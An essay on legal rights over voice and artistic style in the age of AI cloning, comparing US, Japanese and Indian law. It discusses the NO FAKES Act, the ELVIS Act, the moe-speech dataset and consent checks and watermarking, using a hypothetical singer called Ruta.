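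Publicity statutes generally don't mention style, and courts disagree about whether it is protected. In 2013 a federal appeals court counted a football player's style of play as part of his likeness in a video game, and a federal court in Texas has recognised "performing style" as part of a persona. But in 2008 a New York federal court held that the state's statute doesn't cover a person's style of performance. It rejected a publicity claim by a street performer known as the Naked Cowboy over an advertisement that showed a cartoon sweet in his hat, boots and underwear. The football case only partly supports a right in style, because the game also copied the player's height, weight and shirt number. His style helped to identify him, but the ruling wouldn't stop another athlete from playing the same way.

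### Impersonators in Japan

The Japanese Justice Ministry's panel explained why an AI copy of a singer may be unlawful when an impersonator's act is not. According to the ministry's summary, an impersonator normally appears under his own name and with his own face. People also watch him for his skill, so he isn't solely exploiting the singer's appeal. He may infringe her right of publicity only if the audience believes the performance is hers, for example because he has concealed his own name.

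Suppose an impersonator named Tomas performs a show called "Tomas Does Ruta". The title protects him because people can see from it that they are paying to see Tomas. The title "AI Ruta" has the opposite effect, because the song has no other performer. The panel assumed that people listen to an AI cover mainly for the singer's voice, so the song's maker could not easily defend it by arguing that prompting and editing take skill too.

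The panel also counted manner of singing as evidence of whose voice a recording contains. In its guide, the Japan Actors Union tells members that manner of speaking counts in the same way. If two AI songs are equally close to Ruta's timbre but only one has her slides and whispers, listeners are more likely to identify that one as Ruta. Its maker is therefore more likely to be liable, even though the songs differ only in style.

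Under the Justice Ministry's draft, naming the singer in the title isn't enough if the voice sounds nothing like hers. It is less clear how much of the resemblance must come from timbre. A lawyer for Ruta could argue that a different voice with all her singing habits does sound something like her. If courts accepted that, singers with an unusual manner would gain something close to a right in their style, but those who sing plainly would not.

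### The argument for a right in style

The case for going further is that an artist spends years developing her style, and AI can copy it cheaply and in any quantity. The copies take work away from her, so people who make them should need her permission.

Developing a style takes labour, but labour alone doesn't usually create a right. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, despite the work of compiling them. Ruta's style is also partly other people's work. She may have learned her slides from an older singer, who learned them from someone else. If the right belonged to whoever sang that way first, Ruta might need that singer's permission to release her own albums.

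The best evidence that AI can copy a style comes from writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. In one condition, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received instructions and sample passages. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of 30 authors from this group by training it further on that author's complete works.

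Readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers themselves, who did not judge their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for prompting are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| | Experts: closer to the author's style | Experts: better written | Public: closer to the author's style | Public: better written |
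|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI with instructions and samples | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's works | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a novel. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better, perhaps even without fine-tuning.

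This is strong evidence that prose style can be imitated cheaply over a page or so, but there is less evidence that singing style can be. Tests such as the one for SoulX-Singer measure how closely a clone matches a singer's timbre, which is evidence about identity. They don't show whether a model can phrase a new song as Ruta would.

The claim that copies take work from the artist has weaker support. The human excerpts in the study were by other writers imitating the authors, so the AI was competing with imitators rather than with Han Kang. The result suggests that a ghostwriter or a jingle singer hired to sound like somebody famous is more likely to lose work than the famous person is. Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured preferences rather than sales, and their readers didn't know who had written what, whereas many people buy a Han Kang novel because Han Kang wrote it.

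For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Many no longer trusted their own judgment, and they saw the technology as a threat to their livelihoods. Their fear is understandable, but it doesn't show that they lost income. The paper also cites Erickson, who found that the firms he studied had changed people's roles rather than replacing people when they adopted AI.

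The threat is probably greater for artists hired for a look rather than a name. A publisher that wants a watercolour fox for a book cover may not care who painted it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also mention a study of visual art by Porquet and colleagues, who point out that artists can consider an AI copy of their style a failure while other people use it to replace them. A right in style might do little for these artists, because it is harder for an artist to prove that a style is hers when fewer people associate it with her.

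Even if AI copies do take work from an artist, that doesn't mean people should need her permission to make them. Tomas may take bookings from Ruta by singing in her style for half the price, and nobody thinks he needs a licence. The AI seems unfair because a company uses her own recordings to build her competitor. That supports requiring permission to train, which would leave the style free for everyone else. In the writing study, the experts preferred the AI's work only after the team had trained it on the authors' books, so a rule requiring permission to train would have covered the imitations that worked best.

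A rule about fine-tuning has its own problems. Crowell & Moring note that in June 2025 two California judges found, for different reasons, that training on copyrighted works was fair use in the cases before them. A company could also commission writers to imitate an author and train on the imitations. If newer models can copy a style from instructions alone, the rule won't cover them.

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that a style is a combination of expressive choices, and that copyright may protect the combination, even across several works, when it wouldn't protect any one choice. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and her co-authors had argued the opposite in comments to the Copyright Office in October 2023, writing that a style people can identify only by looking at several works together is too abstract to protect. The disagreement matters most for an artist like Ruta, whose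 slides, whispers and shanties are each common but may be unique in combination. Sobel's approach could protect her without giving her control over whispering, but a songwriter would struggle to know in advance how many of her habits he could borrow.

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, proposed a different limit in 2023. Its Federal Anti-Impersonation Right would let an artist sue people who intentionally imitate her personal style or likeness with AI for commercial gain. It would not apply to Tomas or to people who resemble her by chance. But a court would still have to decide which parts of her style were personal to her. Rules about training and misleading labels avoid that question and address the two clearest complaints, that somebody used the artist's work or her name without asking.

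### From a shared genre to a false name

Suppose someone who has never signed a contract with Ruta uses AI to make a song and sells it. In each row of the table, the song takes more from her than in the row above.

| What the song takes | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Her genre: sea shanties with dance beats | Free | Free |
| Her technique: slides and whispers in a different voice | Usually free, unless a court finds that they identify her | Usually free, but they count against the maker if the timbre is also similar |
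| "In the style of Ruta" in the title, with a different voice | Voice rights don't apply, but use of her name may be unlawful if it misleads buyers or advertises a product | Not a use of her voice, but may exploit her name |
| A near copy of her timbre, without her name | Right of publicity in some states; the NO FAKES Act if it passes | Right of publicity, if customers identify her and the song mainly exploits her appeal |
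| The same copy, sold as a new song by Ruta | Right of publicity and laws against false endorsement; the NO FAKES Act if it passes | Right of publicity; also unfair-competition law if her name or voice is a well-known sign of her business |

Copyright doesn't apply to any of these songs unless the maker has copied a melody, lyrics or recorded sounds, although it may apply to the copies he used for training.

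The outcome in the third row depends on where Ruta's name appears. If it appears only in the prompt, buyers never see it, and a user who gets back a different voice has probably done nothing unlawful. SAG-AFTRA's Commercials Contract is stricter with advertisers, though. Some developers block such prompts themselves. By 2024, OpenAI had designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist.

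A music generator asked for Ruta's style may also reproduce her timbre, even if the user didn't intend it, because her recordings contain both. If he then sells the song, his case moves from the third row to the fourth. He could say that the resemblance was an accident, but that is harder to believe if he typed her name. In its discussion of sexual images, the Justice Ministry's draft says that a resemblance is not accidental if the user adjusted his prompts to produce it, even if the training data did not include the person.

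A company might try to avoid all this by hiring Tomas to record a voicebank while imitating Ruta. He has agreed to everything, and none of the recordings are hers. But buyers of the voicebank never see Tomas or admire his skill, and if it has an invented name, they may well think that Ruta recorded it. In Japan, the company might not get the protection that Tomas has on stage. In California, deliberately imitating a well-known voice to sell a product is close to what Ford did to Bette Midler. The company would be much safer if it asked Tomas to sing in his own voice and borrow only Ruta's slides and whispers.

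## Uses that need no permission

Nobody needs Ruta's permission to imitate her vocal slides and whispers, because the law generally doesn't protect style. But a right over digital replicas does cover a reporter who plays a clone of her voice to warn listeners that it is fake, so he needs an exception to do this without her permission.

Without exceptions, such a right would give people a good deal of control over what others say about them. Ruta could stop the reporter from playing the fake, a biographer from dramatising her quarrels with her record label and a comedian from mocking her. Her town's mayor would have the same power and probably more reason to use it.

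Some uses need no permission because the right doesn't cover them, and others because an exception allows them. The version of the NO FAKES Act now before the U.S. Senate covers only computer-generated replicas that are highly realistic. Tomas's stage impression of Ruta isn't computer-generated, and a squeaky cartoon of her isn't realistic, so the bill covers neither. If a platform takes the cartoon down, its maker can reply that it isn't a replica, but the maker of a realistic parody has to say which exception protects him and why.

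### The exceptions in the NO FAKES Act

The bill excuses five kinds of use. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Use | Condition | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports coverage | The coverage is "bona fide", meaning genuine, and the replica is its subject or materially relevant to it | Ruta's clone reads the weather |
| Documentary, history and biography, including some fiction | The replica portrays the person as herself and doesn't create a false impression that she took part in an authentic recording | A film presents an invented interview as a real one |
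| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | The work is bona fide, and the use is "consistent with the public interest" | An ordinary love song in Ruta's voice has "parody" in its title |
| Fleeting or negligible use | The bill gives no maximum length | The clone sings throughout a film |
| Related advertising | The advertisement promotes a use in one of the rows above, and the replica is relevant to the subject of the advertised work | The clone sells umbrellas |

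The documentary exception also doesn't cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film, unless the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, protects the use. So a filmmaker can't count on the exception to use a new song in Ruta's voice in his soundtrack.

None of the bill's five exceptions applies if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct, so someone who puts a politician's replica in a pornographic video can't defend it as satire. The bill takes its definition of this conduct from a federal criminal statute, which lists real and simulated sexual acts. A cloned voice reading an obscene text, which voice actors in Japan have complained about, may not "depict" any of these acts. In that case the exceptions could still apply, but the recording would have to be genuine satire or commentary.

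The bill also exempts purely coincidental resemblance to a person who has no public recognition or whose voice has no commercial value. This wouldn't help a company that hires an unknown actress who happens to sound like Scarlett Johansson. But the bill generally makes people liable only if they know they are making an unauthorised replica, so the company could still argue that it had cloned only the actress, with her consent, and didn't know it was replicating anyone else.

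### The bill's progress through the Senate

The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act published a discussion draft in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024 and 2025, neither of which passed. They introduced the current bill on 20 May 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June, after adding the rule on coincidental resemblance. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla had concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla also said the new version was substantially better.

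Cruz voted for the bill in committee but blocked it on the Senate floor. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the formal vote and fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, though he told Blackburn he was "happy to work with" her, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn's co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on 17 November, and the bill was still pending in early December. The Senate can still pass it despite his objections, but would have to set aside time for an ordinary vote.

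### The free-speech objections

The bill's opponents accept that some replicas do harm. In its one-page briefing *NO FAKES Act* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a replica that makes people think somebody has endorsed a product. It argues that existing law deals with many such harms and that Congress should only fill the gaps. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that the law can already punish AI-generated fraud and defamation.

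Critics say the exceptions are vague. On the Senate floor, Cruz asked whether the bill might apply to the AI videos that President Trump shares, or to satire from *The Onion*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the exceptions are a closed list, and that "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" add limits that the First Amendment doesn't contain. A politician who dislikes a parody could argue that it serves no public interest.

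The sponsors correctly reply that the bill expressly protects parody, news and documentaries, so *The Onion* would have a good defence for most of what it publishes. But the bill doesn't define either phrase, and some art fits none of the categories. A ghost story in which a dead singer's replica comforts a fan isn't obviously biography, commentary or parody. A court could still protect it, because the First Amendment applies regardless of which uses the bill lists, but that would be less useful to an artist who can't afford to go to court.

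The National Association of Broadcasters told congressional leaders that the NO FAKES Act preserves First Amendment protections (Patience, 2026, *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act*). But the news exception protects broadcasters most clearly, and they have lawyers to advise them.

The bill's definition of a replica covers a realistic voice or visual likeness, so a song that borrows only Ruta's phrasing is not a replica. EFF went too far when it wrote in June 2026 that the bill would create a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style".

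Another objection is that platforms will remove lawful work before anyone has judged it. EFF calls this a "heckler's veto", meaning that someone who dislikes a video can get it removed by complaining. In a coalition letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) complained that people sending removal notices had to consider only whether something was a replica, and that the definition of a replica didn't exclude satire or parody.

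The 2026 text partly fixes this. The sender must now state a good-faith belief that none of the exceptions applies. A sender who hasn't considered them in good faith owes at least $25,000, although the person whose video was removed would probably have to sue to get it. The sender still doesn't have to consider whether the First Amendment protects a use outside those exceptions. EFF is also right that the bill gives platforms little protection when they judge satire. The bill reduces what a registered platform owes if the platform reasonably believed that a video contained no replica, but not if it reasonably believed that the video was a parody.

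### Counter-notices and labels

The sponsors' main remedy for wrongful removal is the counter-notice, a formal statement by the uploader that the platform removed the work by mistake. NetChoice, a technology industry group, calls the system "unworkable".

The text partly supports this complaint. The uploader must sign on paper in front of a notary, declare under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, and agree that a federal court can hear a case against him. The sender of the original notice can sign electronically without a notary, and so can someone who sends a counter-notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on removing infringing copies from websites.

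A counter-notice must also contain the uploader's address, telephone number and email address, and a platform that decides to restore the video must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice. An anonymous satirist may therefore have to reveal his address to the mayor. Even if he doesn't file a counter-notice, the mayor could ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the platform identify him.

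Even after a perfect counter-notice, the bill lets the platform choose whether to restore the video, and the platform must wait at least 14 days before doing so. If the complainant sues, the platform has to take the video down again. An uploader who knowingly misstates his case, or doesn't consider it in good faith, owes at least $25,000. That is five times the minimum an individual owes for publishing an unlawful replica, so a cautious person may decide not to reply.

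Under the bill, a label is also no defence. If a stranger posts a replica of Ruta and writes "made with AI, not authorised by Ruta", he is as liable as he would be without the label. Anyone who thinks the law should target deception will find this hard to accept. Blackburn defended the bill on the Senate floor as a tool against online scams, but scammers don't label their fakes, so her defence doesn't answer the objection.

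A better reason for the rule is that the right protects people's control over their voices, as well as protecting against deception. Even a labelled song can compete with Ruta's own music or use her voice to praise a political party she detests. But a label may help a use qualify for an exception, because a documentary that tells viewers when they are hearing a replica is less likely to create a false impression that the singer took part.

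### When nobody makes money

Many American states' publicity laws cover only commercial uses, but the NO FAKES Act would cover noncommercial ones too. A fan who gave away an AI cover in Ruta's voice would owe her at least $5,000 if she sued and won. Under the bill, lack of profit mainly protects institutions. Accredited nonprofit schools and universities wouldn't be liable for what they do without any commercial purpose, and certain nonprofit libraries and archives have a separate exemption.

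An individual can also avoid liability by removing a replica as soon as he can after learning it is unauthorised. That would help someone who shared a clone he thought was a real recording, but it may not help the fan, who knew what he was posting.

The Japanese Justice Ministry's report gives the example of someone who posts an AI cover out of curiosity. He infringes the singer's right of publicity only if his sole aim was to exploit her appeal, so he can argue, more plausibly than a seller could, that he wanted to find out what the software could do. But he could have tested the software without posting the song, and if listeners come for the singer's voice, he still benefits from her appeal.

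A free song can replace a paid one, and the platform may earn advertising revenue from it even if the fan doesn't. An insulting song also hurts Ruta just as much if it is free. These harms weaken the argument for excusing free uses, which is that a hobbyist isn't taking money from anyone and would never have bought a licence. Profit seems more relevant to how much somebody should pay than to whether he needed permission. The bill reflects this only in part, because if Ruta suffered no other loss, an individual who earned nothing would owe the same $5,000 as one who earned $4,000.

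### Contracts that forbid what the law allows

A use that a statute exempts can still breach a contract. Bushiroad Music forbids buyers of its singing voices to make songs that appear to support a political party, and the NO FAKES Act's exceptions wouldn't release them from that term. A buyer who has one of those voices sing a mock endorsement of a candidate may be safe under the Act but in breach of her licence. A stranger who clones the voice and makes the same joke has more freedom than the buyer because he has accepted no licence.

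There is a reasonable case for letting companies ban satire made with their voicebanks. The First Amendment restrains governments rather than private companies, the singer might not have recorded the voicebank without the ban, and the buyer can choose another voice. The case is weaker if every official voice has a similar ban, because satirists would then have to use clones. Contracts can also leave room for free speech, as SAG-AFTRA's games agreement does for some replicas.

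### A mayor, a dead singer and a patient

If a resident posts a video in which a realistic replica of the mayor sings a lullaby to the town's potholes, the exception should apply, because the video is a parody about a public official's work. It might apply even if a few viewers were fooled, since only the documentary exception mentions false impressions. A video in which the replica calmly announces the wrong date for an election would be much harder to defend as bona fide satire.

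If the lullaby were in Ruta's voice, the resident would be using one person's voice to mock another. The bill covers satire as well as parody and doesn't require the joke to be about the person copied. Ruta could still argue that using her voice this way isn't consistent with the public interest.

The mayor may be able to keep the video offline for a while without winning the argument. If she sends a notice 20 days before an election and the platform removes the video that day, the resident might need two days to find a notary and reply. The video could then return four days before the vote at the earliest, if the platform agreed to restore it and the mayor didn't sue.

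Suppose the older singer from whom Ruta learned her slides died five years ago, and a filmmaker making a documentary about her wants a replica of her voice to read her letters. Morgan Neville did something similar in *Roadrunner*, his 2021 film about the chef Anthony Bourdain, and drew criticism when viewers learned that he had used software to voice some of the lines. Under the bill, the filmmaker could use the replica without the heirs' permission, as long as he made clear that the singer never recorded the letters. He would probably need their permission to have the replica sing a new song over the closing credits.

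A patient who wants her voice back usually doesn't need an exception, because she can authorise the replica herself. The country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his speech after a stroke in 2013, released a song in 2024 with vocals that AI generated from his old recordings. If Ruta did the same, the main obstacle might be an earlier contract. An agency with an exclusive licence for every use of her replica could object, and the bill has no medical exception to override that licence.

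Ruta's situation is worse if the stroke leaves her unable to understand a licence, because a living adult must sign her own and her family apparently couldn't sign for her. They could still use the model at home, because the bill covers only replicas made available to the public.

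## Who is liable for an unlicensed voice

If somebody posts a replica of Ruta's voice online without permission, the obvious person to sue is the poster, but that person may be anonymous, broke or abroad. She might do better suing the platform that hosts the audio, the company that made the cloning tool, or the people who collected the recordings and trained the model.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, already covers some of them. It treats a simulation of a person's voice as that person's own voice. Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) explains that the Act also extended the state's older law from advertising to any unauthorised commercial use. The table compares the Act with the federal bill and the Japanese Justice Ministry's report.

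| | NO FAKES Act (bill) | ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Japanese report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who posts the audio | Liable if he knows the use is unauthorised or deliberately avoids finding out | Liable if he knows it is unauthorised | Liable if his sole aim is to exploit the voice's commercial appeal, or if he violates the person's dignity |
| Platform | Liable if it ignores a valid notice | Liable if it knows; no notice procedure | A court can order it to delete the audio |
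| Maker of the cloning tool | Liable if the tool is mainly for copying specific people without permission, or marketed that way | Liable if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular person's voice | May infringe by selling easy imitation of celebrities |
| Seller of training data | No express rule | No express rule | May infringe if the data targets or advertises a particular performer |
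| Developer who trains | No express rule | No express rule | No agreement |

### Knowledge and notice

The stranger who fed Ruta's chorus to a cloning model knows she didn't agree, so he would be liable under either American text, unless an exception applied. A fan who reposts his song, thinking it comes from Ruta's new album, would not be liable.

Lawyers disagree about whether Tennessee's law covers people who give the audio away. JD Supra's *Tennessee Expands Right-of-Publicity Statute to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* reads it as limiting users' liability to commercial uses, but finds the provisions on publishers less clear. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* warns that noncommercial deepfakes could also lead to liability. Unauthorised use can also be a Class A misdemeanor, according to the National Law Review.

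The federal bill bases platforms' liability on notice rather than knowledge. A platform isn't liable for a user's upload until it receives a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one, even if a moderator hears the song and feels certain it is fake. This spares platforms from arguing in court about what each moderator knew. It also lets them leave an obvious fake online until somebody complains, so Ruta has to find the songs herself.

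The Senate version of the bill would also remove platforms' defence under Section 230 by classing the new right as intellectual property. Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, but not from intellectual-property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity laws count as intellectual property under Section 230, so Tennessee's law is less certain to work against a platform.

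In Japan, a performer can ask a court to make a platform delete an infringing post. The request fails if the platform no longer hosts the post, which is why Kenjiro Tsuda lost his case against TikTok.

### General tools and tools for copying named people

Under the NO FAKES Act, a company can be liable for a cloning product if it designed the product primarily to copy specifically identified people without permission, if the product has little other commercial use, or if the company markets it for such copying. An app named "AI Ruta" after a singer would probably meet one of these conditions. A program that clones the voice in any clip a user supplies generally wouldn't, unless its maker advertised it with a slogan like "Sing like Ruta tonight".

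The maker of a general tool also gets a safe harbour, so it isn't liable for the replicas its users publish. Repeated complaints don't end this protection.

Tennessee's wording is less clear. A zero-shot cloning tool always produces a particular person's voice, so Ruta's lawyer could call that its primary function. The maker would reply that the law covers only tools built around one person. Wilson Sonsini add that the maker must know the use was unauthorised, which a company with millions of users can usually deny. Donaldson (2026) points out in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the federal bill wouldn't settle the question by replacing the state law.

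The Japanese panel reasoned that a model isn't itself a voice or a face, so selling one doesn't directly fit the Supreme Court's examples of infringement. But according to the Justice Ministry's summary, a company that charges for an AI that easily imitates celebrities, and uses that ease as a selling point, is exploiting their appeal and infringes their publicity rights. A court could order it to stop. The Chinese company that sold *Genshin Impact* voice packs advertised its product in much the same way.

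A tool's maker may also share liability for what users post. The Justice Ministry's draft compares this with a 2001 Supreme Court case about a company that leased karaoke machines. The company should have checked that its customer had a music licence before handing over a machine, because infringement was likely and the check was easy. Reasonable safeguards put a cloning company in a better position, but a court is more likely to find it negligent if it ignores a complaint that its tool produces a near copy of an actor's voice.

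Unlike the American safe harbour, this gives Japanese companies a reason to act on complaints. The American rule is easier to apply in advance, because developers can tell whether they are building "AI Ruta" but not what a judge will later consider a reasonable safeguard.

India's courts have gone further than American or Japanese law. On 26 July 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order for the singer Arijit Singh against defendants including companies that offered AI versions of his voice. Judge R. I. Chagla held that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without their permission violates their personality rights. The order also covered Singh's vocal style and manner of singing, which American and Japanese law mostly leave unprotected. The same court gave the singer Asha Bhosle a similar order in September 2025.

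The order in Singh's case came before a trial, so it is weaker authority than a final judgment. Its wording could also be too broad. If "any voice into that of a celebrity" covers a general tool that also works on celebrities' voices, it covers nearly every cloning tool. The facts support a narrower reading, because the companies offered Singh's voice in particular.

### Selling data and training on it

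The Japanese panel treated data sellers much like toolmakers. Selling a dataset of one actor's voice for buyers to train on may infringe her publicity right. Selling a large mixed dataset generally doesn't, but it may if the seller announces that her voice is in it.

The panel disagreed on whether training a model to produce a particular actor's voice could by itself infringe. Some members thought it could, because the project as a whole aims to exploit her appeal. Others found it hard to fit training into the Supreme Court's categories, presumably because no customer has heard anything yet. The disagreement matters less in practice because the panel thought a court could intervene before release if a developer was training on her voice to reproduce it and was likely to offer an infringing product.

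Under the NO FAKES Act, a developer who trained a model on Ruta's albums and kept it private would not be liable to her, though her label might still have a copyright claim over the copies he made.

### Removing the actors' names from moe-speech

Moe-speech is a free collection of Japanese voice acting for training speech models. When it caused an argument in early 2024, it contained about 363,000 audio files taken from PC games, according to Automaton's *AI learning dataset full of Japanese video game voice lines sparks controversy* (2024). A later version, *moe-speech-plus*, has about 623 hours of audio from 473 characters. Each character has a folder labelled with a random code instead of a name.

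The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MoeSpeech License*, protects this anonymity by barring users from publishing the name of an actor, character or game, or revealing which characters come from the same game. Users may not share even one audio file, but they may freely publish models they train on the data, without crediting it.

Removing the names has some merit. Nobody can search the dataset for a favourite actor, and labelling a model with a code avoids trading on the actor's reputation. Researchers routinely remove names from medical records for similar reasons.

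A voice identifies its owner even without a name attached, whereas a stranger may be unable to tell whose an unnamed medical record is. Anyone who knows an actor's work may recognise her after listening to a few files, and speaker-comparison software could match a folder of recordings to her published roles. Because the dataset keeps each character's recordings separate, a user can also train a model on one person's voice.

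The anonymity also makes it harder for actors to find out that their voices are in the dataset, so they can't easily object or ask for removal. An actor who recognised her own voice could say so publicly without breaching the licence, unless she had accepted it. A colleague who had downloaded the data would breach it by publishing her name. Removing names therefore can't replace consent, which requires the actor to know about the copying.

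Labeling voices with codes instead of names may still reduce legal risk. Under the Japanese panel's reasoning, a seller of a mixed dataset faces more risk if it names the actors. The federal bill's tool rule likewise refers to "specifically identified" people, and a court might decide that this excludes someone whose voice is listed only under a code. A rule meant to stop companies from trading on famous names could therefore give them a reason to hide whose voices they use.

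The moe-speech licence relies on Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which permits some uses of works for purposes other than enjoying them, including machine learning. Even if the exception applies, it protects against a claim by the owner of the recordings but not against a claim by the actor over her voice.

*MangaVox*, a research dataset of acted manga dialogue, shows that dataset makers can get consent from performers. All its performers agreed to the release of their recordings and to research use. It contains only 9 hours of speech, about 1.4% as much as moe-speech-plus, but its makers had to hire and direct the performers as well as get their consent. A developer who needs hundreds of hours would have to spend much more to do the same.

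### What an infringer pays

Under the NO FAKES Act, an individual owes at least $5,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised replica, however many people hear it, so the stranger would owe at least $60,000 for twelve songs in Ruta's voice. A company that isn't an online service owes at least $25,000 per work, as does a platform that has made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules.

A platform that hasn't made that effort owes $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, which it would reach after 150 plays. If the singer's actual losses plus the infringer's profits come to more, she can claim those instead. A court may add punitive damages for deliberate wrongdoing.

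For illegal cloning products, the minimum is $5,000 per product for an individual and $25,000 for most companies, but $750,000 for a platform that hasn't tried to comply. The bill's definition of a platform excludes websites whose main function is distributing such products. As written, the bill could therefore set a lower minimum for a site devoted to celebrity clones than for a general platform that hasn't tried to comply, although the site's profits might make up the difference.

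Japan has no fixed sums for this. Courts usually estimate what the performer would have charged for a licence, often by multiplying the infringer's sales by a royalty rate. The Justice Ministry's draft collects examples, none of which involve AI voices:

| Unauthorised use | Basis for the estimate | Award |
|---|---|---:|
| Magazine about the actor Bae Yong-joon (2010) | Price, copies sold, his usual licence fees and how prominently he appeared | ¥4 million |
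| Photo books of the pop group Arashi and others (2013) | 10% of the price of each copy printed | ¥3.1–7.8 million per person |
| Band merchandise sold after a contract ended (2023) | 35% of sales, the rate in the old contract | ¥12,000 per member |
| A performer's videos shown in shops (2025) | The performer's usual fee, reduced because the shops were reusing existing videos | ¥1 million per video |

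The band members' award shows that if an infringer sells little, the notional fee may not cover the cost of a lawyer's letter. The draft suggests improving this method by having courts imagine the two sides negotiating after the infringement had come to light, when the performer could demand more than her ordinary rate.

If the performer sells a competing product, she can also argue that the infringer's profit is the measure of her loss. Courts have not awarded money for distress in publicity cases since the 2012 Pink Lady judgment, but they can when someone violates a person's dignity. In 2015 a court awarded ¥750,000 for distress over magazine pictures that combined women's faces with drawings of naked breasts.

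Tsuda's case shows how much the American and Japanese methods can differ. The TikTok account earned roughly $3,000 a month for 15 months, or about $45,000, from at least 188 videos. A royalty of 10% to 35% would give Tsuda between $4,500 and $15,750. Under the NO FAKES Act, an individual uploader would owe at least $940,000 for the same videos. The American sum is far more likely to deter people, but it seems excessive for an uploader who narrated trivia and probably couldn't pay it.

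### How well voice-cloning companies check for consent

A lawsuit does little for a person whose cloned voice has already spread. Some companies try to prevent unauthorised cloning, but their checks vary a good deal. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products in which its researchers tried to clone people's voices from publicly available recordings.

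| Product | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The user ticks a box to confirm that he has the right to clone the voice | No technical obstacle |
| Resemble AI | The user must record the sample live | The researchers played a recording through a computer's speakers |
| Descript | The speaker must read out a consent statement | Harder to get around, though a clone made elsewhere could read it |

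No later public test seems to have covered the same products, and companies may have changed their checks since. Lovo has gone bankrupt.

A spoken consent check works best if the service chooses a new sentence each time and uses software to confirm that the statement and the voice sample come from the same person. Such software can be accurate with real voices. In 2020 Desplanques and colleagues reported results for their system ECAPA-TDNN on a standard collection of celebrity interviews. When set so that both error rates were equal, it wrongly accepted different speakers 0.87% of the time and wrongly rejected the same speaker 0.87% of the time.

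That figure doesn't measure how often the software would accept a clone. SoulX-Singer's clones scored well on a similar program, so a user who has already cloned Ruta with one tool might pass a second tool's check. A check would still stop casual users, who are probably much more common.

### Watermarks and matching

A watermark is a pattern that a company adds to synthetic audio, too faint for listeners to notice but detectable by software. It can help a platform label the audio or trace it to the tool that made it, but it doesn't prevent cloning. In a 2025 study, Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking methods against 22 kinds of attempts to remove the mark, including ordinary distortions, and no method survived them all. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a recording is real. If false alarms are rare, finding one is good evidence that the recording is synthetic.

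Under the NO FAKES Act, once someone has reported a fake, a platform for user uploads must remove later uploads that match its "digital fingerprint". One kind of fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Different files almost never produce the same hash, but changing a single byte changes the hash, so a user could avoid a match by trimming half a second from a recording. The bill lets platforms use techniques that recognise altered copies, but doesn't require them to.

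Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) predicts that platforms will need robust systems for identifying content. YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploads with copyrighted works, gives some idea of the errors to expect. In the first half of 2021 it generated about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them and won about 60% of those disputes, so at least 0.3% of all claims failed. The true error rate may be higher, since some people don't dispute mistaken claims and these figures don't count the copies that the system missed.

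Neither kind of fingerprint would detect a new song in Ruta's voice. To find one, a platform would have to search for the voice itself, and would risk removing songs by people who naturally sound like her.

### Open models

The main objection to all these rules is that anyone can download an open cloning model and run it at home. That user doesn't have to accept a voicebank licence or pass a consent check, and can delete the code that adds a watermark. The developer can't recall downloaded copies of the model, and the federal bill's safe harbour would normally protect the developer of a general model.

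One reply is that most people who profit from a clone eventually have to publish or sell something. The stranger can make Ruta's songs in private, but he needs a platform to reach listeners, and the platform can remove the songs and may have to identify him. An advertiser is easier to find because its name is on the product. Liability for publication and sale can therefore give performers much of the protection against commercial copying that a contract would, provided they can afford to enforce it.

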